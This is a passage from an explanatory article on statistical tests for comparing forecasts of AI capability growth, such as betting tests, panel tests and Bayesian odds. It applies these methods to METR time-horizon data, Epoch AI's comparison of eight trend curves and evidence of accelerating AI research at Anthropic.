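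Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2023), in *Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data*, use a slightly different p-value, which counts only the patterns strictly further from zero than the real one. The p-value is therefore zero when one forecast wins in every group. This lets their test reject with five groups, but with a false-alarm rate of 6.25%. Averaging within groups makes symmetry more plausible, since averages of many results are closer to normal, but symmetry is still an assumption. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) notes that a small, fixed number of groups requires symmetry in the actual sample, because the analyst cannot estimate a group's variance reliably.

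An alternative is an ordinary t-test on the group averages, which works with as few as two groups. At the 5% level, the test becomes stricter if the groups differ in variance. Zhu and Timmermann tried it on 100 forecasts from a short rolling window with skewed errors. The Diebold-Mariano test gave false alarms 20% of the time, compared with 6% for a t-test on the averages of the two halves. But with two groups the critical value is 12.7, so the two averages must be nearly equal for the test to reject.

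### Betting against the reference

Sequential tests, unlike ordinary tests, let an analyst look at the evidence after every release. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated a t-test at the 5% level on 600 outcomes. When the analyst also looked after 150, 300 and 450 outcomes and stopped at the first significant result, the false-alarm rate was 12%.

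Their solution is a betting game. The analyst starts with a capital of 1 and bets part of it against the reference forecast before each outcome. Afterwards the capital becomes

new capital = old capital × (1 + λx)

Here λ is the bet, between 0 and 1. The variable x is the reference's loss minus the rival's loss, divided by the largest amount by which the reference could have won. The lowest possible value of x is therefore −1, so the capital can never become negative.

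The null hypothesis is that the reference is at least as good as the rival at every date, given everything known when the forecasts were made. If this is true, every bet is fair or unfavourable, and no strategy can make the capital grow on average. The chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so the analyst can reject the null at the 5% level as soon as it reaches 20. The argument does not require the loss difference to be stationary or the outcomes to be independent.

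Suppose the rival wins by the full amount every time, so that x is always 1, and the analyst always bets one half. The capital grows by a factor of 1.5 per outcome, reaching 17.1 after seven outcomes and 25.6 after eight, so the test rejects after eight. One full defeat before then would halve the capital and delay rejection until the eleventh outcome. If the analyst bet everything each time, the capital would reach 32 after five full wins, but a single full defeat would reduce it to zero.

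Henzi and Ziegel designed the test for yes-or-no events, such as whether the time horizon will pass 24 hours by a certain date. They also derived the bet that makes the capital grow fastest if the analyst's guess about the true probability is right. Suppose the reference always gives 30%, the rival always gives 70%, and the true probability is 70%. With squared-error loss, the best bet is 0.4, and the capital takes roughly 36 questions to reach 20. If the reference gives 10% and the rival correctly gives 90%, the best bet is 0.8, and the capital reaches 20 after about eight questions.

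Squared errors in doublings have no upper limit, so the analyst cannot use them in this way. Absolute errors work because the difference between them can never exceed the gap between the forecasts. If the reference predicts 3 doublings, the rival 5, and the outcome is 4.5, the rival's error is smaller by 1, out of a possible 2. With a bet of one half, the capital grows by a quarter. However, absolute errors reward forecasters for reporting their median instead of their mean.

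Rejecting Henzi and Ziegel's null hypothesis means only that the reference was worse at some date. In the earlier example with steady growth of 3.2 doublings a year, curve B was closer at first and curve A later. Neither was at least as good at every date, so two betting tests, one with each curve as the reference, could both reject. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, instead test whether the rival has been no better on average up to each date. In their simplest version, with x between −1 and 1, the capital after n outcomes is

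capital = exp(λ × sum of the x values − λ²n/2)

With λ at one half, it again takes eight full wins in a row to reach the threshold. But the capital falls by 12% whenever the forecasts tie, which makes small advantages slow to detect. Their main version reduces this penalty by using the observed variance, and gives a confidence interval that stays valid however often the analyst checks the results. Even so, when they compared FiveThirtyEight's probabilities with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games, it took about 10,000 games to show clearly that the odds were better. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends the approach to many forecasts, as in the model confidence set, provided the loss differences are bounded or rarely extreme.

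Long lead times complicate the betting. If forecasters publish a year-ahead forecast every quarter, the three previous forecasts are still open when the analyst bets on the newest one. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) points out that the analyst can then no longer multiply all the bets together and still be free to stop at any time. Henzi and Ziegel split the forecasts into four sequences, each with one outcome a year, and average the four capitals. Eight full wins in every sequence would take eight years of outcomes.

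The analyst also has to account for bets that are still open before stopping. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) describes two ways to do this. The analyst can wait another four quarters and ignore what happens in them, or divide the average capital by e × ln 4 (about 3.8) and stop at once. Dividing raises the number of full wins needed in each sequence from 8 to 11.

### Panels of many series

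A panel contains forecasts of several series, such as scores on a dozen AI benchmarks at the end of each quarter. Qu and colleagues describe a safe way to test the average loss difference across the whole panel. The analyst averages the loss differences across all series on each date, then applies the Diebold-Mariano test to those averages. Correlation between series isn't a problem because the variation in the averages already reflects it. But the test has only one observation per date, so 144 loss differences from 12 benchmarks over 12 quarters are reduced to 12 observations.

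To get more out of the panel, an analyst can average over time within each group of series and treat the groups as independent, but shocks common to all groups break that independence. When Qu and colleagues simulated such a shock, tests at the 5% level gave false alarms 15% to 20% of the time with five groups and 27% to 29% with ten. Adding groups made the problem worse because it reduced the estimated standard error without reducing the effect of the shock. In another design, where common shocks entered the loss differences directly, the false-alarm rate was between 50% and 80%.

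Removing the estimated correlation between groups brought the rate back to about 5% in those simulations, which had at least 50 dates. With ten groups, the analyst has to estimate 55 variances and covariances, and 12 quarters are far too few for that.

An earlier paper by Timmermann and Zhu, also called *Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data*, gives conditions under which many series on one date are enough to compare forecasts. It also proposes tests that take the common shocks as given. These tests can show which forecast did better under the shocks that occurred, but not which would do better under new ones.

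Common shocks especially affect comparisons between rival trend curves. An unexpectedly good result favours whichever forecast is higher. If each forecast is higher on half of the benchmarks, these effects largely cancel. But a superexponential forecast is higher than an exponential one on every benchmark, so an unexpectedly good year for AI favours it on all of them.

### Bayesian comparison

A Bayesian analyst starts with a probability for each forecast and updates it with the results:

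posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed results under one forecast divided by their probability under the other. It requires no minimum number of results. In the earlier example of curves A and B, a single noisy result was about seven times as likely under B as under A. Someone who began with even odds should now give B a probability of 88%. Someone who began by giving B a probability of 10% should now give it 45%, and so should still think A more likely.

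The prior matters less visibly when the rivals are families of curves. In the earlier comparison of a straight line and a quadratic, suppose the estimated curvature is two standard errors above zero, which is barely significant in an ordinary test. To calculate a likelihood for the quadratic, the analyst must specify in advance which curvatures are plausible. The table uses a normal prior centred on zero and even odds between the two curves.

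| Standard deviation of the prior, in standard errors of the estimate | Odds after seeing the data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 to 1 for the quadratic |
| 3 | 1.9 to 1 for the quadratic |
| 10 | 1.4 to 1 for the line |
| 30 | 4.1 to 1 for the line |

A wide prior counts against the quadratic because it spreads probability over extreme curvatures that the data rule out. More data would eventually overcome any of these priors, but with a short record the choice of prior strongly affects the odds, so an analyst should report them under several priors.

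The likelihood also depends on what the analyst assumes about the noise. If three releases each favour B by seven to one, the combined ratio is about 340 to one when their errors are independent, but still about seven to one when they all share the same error. Bayesian methods do not remove this problem, but they let the analyst assume a correlation when there are too few data to estimate it.

### Whether to test for equality at all

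Tests of equal accuracy start from the hypothesis that two forecasts are equally accurate, which hardly anyone believes. Costantini and Kunst (2011), in *On the Usefulness of the Diebold-Mariano Test*, argue that two simple equations are very unlikely to forecast a complicated world exactly equally well. Requiring a significant result before abandoning the simpler equation therefore favours it without justification. In Bayesian terms, this requirement amounts to a strong prior in favour of the simpler equation, and the prior is strongest when the sample is small.

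One response is to estimate the difference and report an interval. The nine loss differences above have an average of 0.4 and a standard error of 0.26, so the 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 1.0 squared doublings. The interval is more informative than "not significant" because it shows that the rival may be slightly worse or much better. But it uses the same standard error as the test, so it is too narrow whenever the test rejects too often.

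Another response is to skip the test and use whichever forecast has the lower average loss. Costantini and Kunst simulated this choice with series of 100 and 200 observations. When one equation was a special case of the other, adding a Diebold-Mariano test made the final forecast worse in almost every setting. In 48 designs where neither equation was a special case of the other, the test improved the forecast in 34 with 100 observations and in 25 with 200, largely because the simpler equation was usually better. In a simulation based on British inflation with 100 observations, adding the test raised the mean squared error from 0.178 to 0.187.

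The objection to selecting without a test is that a forecast can win by luck, especially when there are many rivals. Suppose eight rivals are each truly worse than the reference by 0.2 squared doublings, the loss differences have a standard deviation of 1, and the rivals' averages over nine releases are independent. At least one rival will then beat the reference 92% of the time. On average, the best-scoring rival will appear 0.27 ahead, although it is truly 0.2 behind.

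Choosing the wrong curve adds only 0.2 squared doublings of error to a forecast for next quarter. It would be a much larger mistake to announce that growth has become superexponential because that curve ranked first.

A forecaster who cannot tell which of two rival forecasts is more accurate can average them. The squared error of the midpoint equals the average of the two forecasts' squared errors minus a quarter of the squared gap between them. If two forecasts are equally accurate and two doublings apart, the midpoint's squared error is lower than either forecast's by one squared doubling.

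### Designing a contest

Much of the difficulty comes from testing forecasts that were not made to be tested. The organisers of a contest can avoid some of it by collecting dated forecasts in a public register. Each entry should include numbers for fixed dates and the measure and task version that will decide the outcome. Probabilities are more useful than single numbers because the organisers can then use betting tests and likelihood ratios as well as average losses. Asking for new forecasts every quarter also lets the organisers test each forecaster on the slope more than once.

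The choice of questions matters more than their number. By the earlier calculation, with noise of one doubling, it takes about 100 results to separate forecasts half a doubling apart, but only six to eight to separate forecasts two doublings apart. The organisers should choose dates far enough ahead for the rival forecasts to differ by more than the measurement error.

Yes-or-no questions also need carefully chosen thresholds, because the threshold affects how many questions a test needs. Suppose one forecaster expects 3 doublings and another expects 5, each with normally distributed error and a standard deviation of one doubling, and the second is right. If the question is whether growth will exceed 4 doublings, they give probabilities of 16% and 84%, and a betting test with the best bets needs roughly 12 such questions. If the threshold is 7 doublings, the probabilities are almost zero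 and 2.3%, and the test needs about 670 questions, of which about 15 would resolve as yes. This agrees with Coelho's result for rare events, that the effective sample size is the number of informative outcomes.

The organisers should choose the loss function, the reference forecast and the statistical test before any results arrive. They should also set rules for missing measurements and for scores above the range that an AI capability test can measure. The choice of statistical test alone can determine whether a difference between forecasts counts as significant. When Shin and Schor compared growth forecasts, the difference was significant on three of seven tests.

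Organisers can use simulation to check in advance whether a contest is worth running. They simulate thousands of contests by generating outcomes from each rival's curve, with realistic noise and correlation, and apply the planned test to each contest. If the test identifies the right curve in only a third of them, the organisers can still change the questions.

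## What comparisons of AI progress forecasts have found

Three published studies compare growth curves on AI benchmark results, and none uses a Diebold-Mariano test or Hansen's test. Two found that several curves fit the results about equally well. The third favoured a plateau that later AI models have clearly passed, although a formal comparison of forecasts on those later results shows no statistically significant difference.

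### Eight curves on four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI made the broadest comparison, fitting eight trend curves to four measures of AI capability. Three of the measures were its own Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon on the version 1.1 tasks, and a combination of several mathematics benchmarks. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which AI models have five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools.

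The simplest curve was a straight line, which on METR's measure means exponential growth. The second was two lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other AI models. The third was a line that could change slope once, at a date estimated from the data. The other five bent upwards, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic acceleration to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI constrained these five so that they could not bend downwards. Only the second and third curves could have shown a slowdown, and none of the eight had a plateau.

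For each measure, Epoch AI fitted the curves to the earliest results and scored their forecasts of the later ones, then added one result and repeated the process. It decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their error over the six months after each fit.

On the first three measures, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts overall, but several of the upward-bending curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best forecasts. Developers may have put less effort into training models to work under such tight limits. But WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break in the trend would be hard to detect.

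Six-month forecasts made a few weeks apart are tested against mostly the same outcomes. The table shows how many complete, non-overlapping six-month periods fit between the first forecasts and April 2026.

| Measure | End of the first fit | Separate half-years | Evidence of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | January 2024 | 4 | Strong |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | June 2024 | 3 | Strong |
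| Mathematics index | September 2024 | 3 | Strong |
| WeirdML V2 | January 2025 | 2 | None |

A two-sided sign-flip test at the 5% level needs at least six independent groups to reject equal accuracy, so it could not do so on any of these measures even if one curve had been more accurate in every half-year. The measures also share many AI models, so agreement between three measures does not count as three separate successes.

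Epoch AI checked how stable its rankings were by dropping one observation at a time, or a tenth of the series for daily data. It kept every curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. It calls this "an approximate technique rather than a formal statistical test".

Dropping one result usually changes the average loss difference only slightly. If n independent loss differences have a standard deviation of s, and the deletion affects only the scoring, the average typically moves by s/(n − 1), while its standard error is s/√n. With 16 results, the move is about a quarter of a standard error, so a curve one standard error behind the winner would probably drop out, even though that difference would not be statistically significant. A model confidence set would usually keep more curves.

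Hansen's test would not give reliable p-values for this design either. It excludes expanding windows, and the straight line is a special case of several of its rivals. The constraints make this nesting a bigger problem. If the data bend slightly downwards, the best permitted quadratic is the straight line, so the two forecasts are identical and their loss difference is zero. The test also requires the expected loss differences to be stationary, and the arrival of reasoning models probably changed them.

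### The break at reasoning models

The winning curve has a break in the trend. The line for reasoning models starts higher than the earlier trend would predict and rises two to three times as fast. Epoch AI warns that the label "reasoning model" covers several changes made within a few months. Developers used more reinforcement learning, let models do more computation for each answer, and trained them to write out their reasoning.

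This curve relied on hindsight. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, after the first forecasts on two of the four measures had been made. Before then, nobody outside the companies could have known that the trend in AI progress would soon need a second line, and even afterwards, estimating that line's slope required two reasoning models. The curve's good score is strong evidence that a break occurred, but it doesn't show that anyone could have forecast it.

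A comparison that rejects a single straight line through the whole record also doesn't show whether growth will keep accelerating. The line would be too low for recent AI models if growth had changed once to a faster steady rate or if it were still accelerating, so the result supports both possibilities.

Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of the time horizon are not equal steps in difficulty, so ability can accelerate while the doubling time stays constant. The acceleration on the Epoch Capabilities Index is useful evidence because the index's scale does not come from human working times.

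### Four shapes with different futures

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four shapes for the growth of AI ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. It estimates the abilities of the AI models and the difficulties of the tasks together, directly from successes and failures, instead of fitting a curve to time horizons that have already been estimated. Unlike METR's method, it lets two tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

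On METR's version 1.1 data, all four fitted about equally well. The analysis scored each one by leaving out observations, fitting it to the rest, and checking how much probability it gave to those left out. The scores differed by at most about six points, or about three with METR's older data included. The forecasts were much further apart. The table shows when each path reaches time horizons of one month and 125 years of human work, with 95% intervals for the second date.

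| Path of ability | One month | 125 years | Interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |

The path that levels off almost never reaches either threshold. The straight line represents exponential growth with a doubling time of 4.3 months, and the quadratic represents superexponential growth. The analysis also included a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The data barely changed the prior distribution for that date, so they contained almost no information about it.

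The leave-one-out scores do not measure forecasting accuracy, because the curve used to predict an omitted observation can be fitted to results from later AI models. Epoch AI's expanding windows are closer to real forecasting, but they provide very few independent forecasts.

The author acknowledges that these intervals are also too narrow, because the analysis treats the human working times as exactly known. Someone from METR replied that the data go back to 2019 and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. The author then added the older results, which showed a kink that no single smooth curve followed well. The four shapes still fitted about equally.

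The quadratic forecast reaches one month of work in November 2027, ten months before the straight line does. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, the straight line would still be about 2.3 doublings short at that point. If measurement errors are one doubling, a handful of independent results could then be enough to tell the two forecasts apart.

Forecasts of the time horizon at 80% success depend even more on the analysis. METR reported an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Bayesian analysis estimates 0.8 minutes for a randomly chosen task of a given length, because the hardest tasks pull down the average success rate. Barry's own Bayesian analysis for METR found 80% time horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. An analyst would have to settle this disagreement before scoring forecasts of the 80% time horizon.

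### A plateau fitted in minutes

The evidence for a plateau in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (dated 9 February 2026) comes partly from its two-part curve for base and reasoning capabilities. The paper also fits a simpler sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier releases, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

time horizon = γ / (1 + e^−(δ₁d + δ₂))

Here d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the speed and timing of growth. The inflection point falls on 6 June 2025. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling there, so the fit implies that the time horizon had only one doubling left.

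The sigmoid's mean squared error is 27 squared minutes, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Both errors were measured on the data used to fit the curves. The sigmoid was fitted to minimise this error, whereas METR's exponential was fitted to minimise the error in the logarithm of the time horizon. The paper states that the comparison is unfair for these reasons, and it presents the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast.

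The ranking reverses when errors are measured in doublings. Refitting the same formula to METR's published time horizons for the 15 AI models, with the inflection point fixed on 6 June 2025, gives a ceiling of about 210 minutes and almost exactly the paper's squared error. This curve gives GPT-4 a time horizon of about 19 seconds instead of 5.4 minutes, and GPT-2 about a tenth of a millisecond instead of two seconds. The sigmoid's mean squared error is about 24 squared doublings, against 0.3 for an exponential fitted to the same data. Errors in the early years add very little to the total when measured in minutes, so the sigmoid could score well on that measure despite fitting poorly over most of the period in which the time horizon grew.

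### Testing the plateau on later releases

Later AI models provide a better test than either of these fits. The table extends the refitted sigmoid and two exponentials to four of them. The long-run exponential is a line through the logarithms of the same 15 time horizons and doubles about every 200 days. The recent exponential starts from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes on the version 1.1 tasks and doubles every 131 days, the rate METR reported for AI models released since 2023.

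| Release | Measured time horizon | Sigmoid | Long-run exponential | Recent exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 2.2 hours | Starting point |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.1 hours | 2.9 hours | 7.8 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 3.2 hours | 3.5 hours | 10.8 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | About 40 hours | 3.4 hours | 6.2 hours | 25 hours |

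The first three results are METR's. The fourth is from METR's November 2026 update, in which Kinniment and colleagues used longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The table lists this as 40 hours. The forecasts for GPT-6 Astra assume a release in mid-September.

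All the forecasts were too low. The long-run exponential was lower than the sigmoid until early March 2026, because a line fitted to results since 2019 was already below the newest time horizons when the record ended. The next table compares the losses of these two curves, using a time horizon of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. A positive loss difference favours the exponential.

| Release | Sigmoid, squared doublings | Long-run exponential, squared doublings | Loss difference, squared doublings | Loss difference, thousands of squared minutes |
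|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.6 | 1.3 | −0.6 | −9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.9 | 4.3 | −0.4 | −13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.4 | 4.7 | +0.6 | +29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.6 | 7.2 | +5.4 | +705 |
| Average | 5.6 | 4.4 | +1.2 | +178 |

Each curve is more accurate on two of the four results, so a sign test finds no difference. The Diebold-Mariano statistic is 0.89 when errors are measured in doublings and 1.01 when they are measured in minutes, far below the critical value of 3.18 for a t-test on four results. Both statistics are close to 1 because the loss difference for the last release is much larger than the rest.

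The sigmoid does much worse against the recent exponential. On the last three releases, its average loss is 7.3 squared doublings, compared with 0.37 for the exponential. But the Diebold-Mariano statistic is 2.6 in doublings and 1.3 in minutes, both below the critical value of 4.30 for three results. The exponential wins on all three releases, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.25. The twentyfold difference in average loss is therefore not significant, even if the analyst treats the releases as independent.

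Several features of the record complicate these comparisons:

- METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the sigmoid paper. The result came after the data used for the fit, but it was not in the future when the paper appeared. Without it, the statistic for the sigmoid against the long-run exponential is 1.05 in doublings.
- The four releases leave out GPT-5.2, which METR added to its page on 4 February 2026, also before the paper's date. The sigmoid forecast for that release is higher than the long-run exponential's, and both are too low, so including it would give the sigmoid a third narrow win.
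- The sigmoid and the long-run exponential come from version 1.0 of METR's tasks. Only the first outcome in the table uses that version, and the last uses tasks that METR added in November.
- Claude Mythos Preview is at the 16-hour limit of reliable measurement. Every forecast for it is below 16 hours, so a longer true time horizon would increase all the losses and would make the sigmoid look worse relative to both exponentials.

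### What the ceiling shows without a test

If the sigmoid is correct, no AI model should have a time horizon above three and a half hours. The comparison of average losses hardly uses this prediction, but an analyst can check it without a rival forecast.

The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was above the ceiling, but its confidence interval extended well below the ceiling, so the result was inconclusive. Claude Opus 4.6 provided much stronger evidence, because even the lower end of its interval, which Cotra gives as 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview began at 8.5 hours.

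This plateau does not fit the results even after allowing for the change of tasks. Among the AI models that METR re-estimated, GPT-5 had the largest increase, at 55%. Raising the ceiling by 55% gives 5.4 hours, which is about the lower end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 but well below the interval for Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-6 Astra's result is more than ten times the original ceiling, so the change of tasks would have to have raised estimates by far more than 55% to account for it.

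Four releases are too few to compare average losses, but one result is enough to reject a ceiling if it exceeds that ceiling by more than measurement error is likely to explain.

The long-run exponential's forecasts of 2.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.5 hours for Claude Mythos Preview are also below METR's intervals, so the same check counts against it. The recent exponential's forecasts of 7.8 and 10.8 hours are inside the intervals. The results therefore reject one particular plateau and the long-run exponential, but they are compatible with the recent exponential, which grows faster.

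These measurements are also compatible with superexponential growth. Suppose a curve starts from the same 320 minutes with a first doubling of 131 days, but each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Its forecasts for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview are within 0.02 doublings of the recent exponential's. Its forecast for GPT-6 Astra is 29 hours, compared with the exponential's 25. The accelerating curve has a slightly lower average loss, 0.31 squared doublings against 0.37, but the uncertainty in any one of these measurements is much larger than the gap between the curves.

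The two curves will differ by a factor of two around June 2027, when the exponential predicts about 100 hours and the accelerating curve about 200. To tell them apart then, METR will need tasks that take people several weeks.

These results also do not rule out every plateau. A sigmoid with a ceiling of 1,000 hours could follow almost the same path as an exponential up to 40 hours. METR objects to fitting sigmoids for this reason.

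### Faster growth at Anthropic

METR has found more direct evidence of acceleration at one company, Anthropic. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff spent eleven weeks at the company examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

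This tests directly whether the slope changed, using all the data, instead of comparing forecasts. A ratio of 1 would mean no change, and 1 is outside the interval. However, the interval depends on the analysis. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes AI models from other companies.

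METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress and make the acceleration look larger than it is. Alternatively, its AI models may be less specialised in benchmark tasks than other companies' models, which would not exaggerate the acceleration.

A single jump could also account for part of the increase. *dprkay's Shortform* (November 2026) redrew METR's graph using only Anthropic's larger AI models. A jump when the Mythos family arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, matched the points well. METR's assessment argues against a jump alone, but dprkay's version also includes faster growth. As with the reasoning models, a forecaster would need to know how much of the increase was a one-time gain before extending the curve.

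Outsiders can repeat only part of this analysis, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Its conclusion still matters for choosing between curves, because METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI itself, and many superexponential forecasts rely on that feedback. But a switch to a faster exponential rate in October 2025 would produce the same measured change in slope, so the case for further acceleration depends on METR's explanation as well as the measured curve.

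The evidence from METR's public measurements is similar. Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months in the November update, compared with 131 days (4.3 months) in January. The shorter time could reflect faster progress, but METR also changed the tasks between the two estimates.

### Judgmental forecasts and different outcomes

Forecasters using judgment can combine a trend with reasons to expect it to change. Cotra did this by setting a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026, above the long-run trend. If GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours were the final outcome, this adjustment would have been in the right direction but too small, with the median about 0.7 doublings too low, compared with one full doubling for a trend forecast of 20 hours.

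The outcome would be at Cotra's 80th percentile of 40 hours. A well-calibrated forecaster should see outcomes at or above that percentile one time in five, so this doesn't show that Cotra's forecast was badly calibrated. A single outcome also cannot show that Cotra's judgment is generally better than extending a trend.

Commentators have reached opposite conclusions about the forecasts in *AI 2027* because they judged them by different outcomes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the speed-up at Anthropic that progress is several months ahead of the scenario. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that the scenario is far too optimistic, based on how AI models perform on real work inside OpenAI and Google.

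Naam compares the length of tasks that AI models complete with 80% success. Estimates derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's measurements are 33 times the figure from inside OpenAI and 41 times the one from Google. The original *AI 2027* forecasts are 111 and 114 times those figures. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than either forecast implied.

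These ratios correspond to gaps of five to seven doublings, while the two sets of forecasts differ by only about one and a half. Most of the apparent error therefore comes from replacing self-contained, automatically scored tasks with messier work inside companies. Naam's comparison is important evidence about how useful AI models are at work, but a poor test of a forecast about METR's tasks. Mowshowitz's comparison has a similar limit, because faster research at one company does not show what length of task its AI models can complete.
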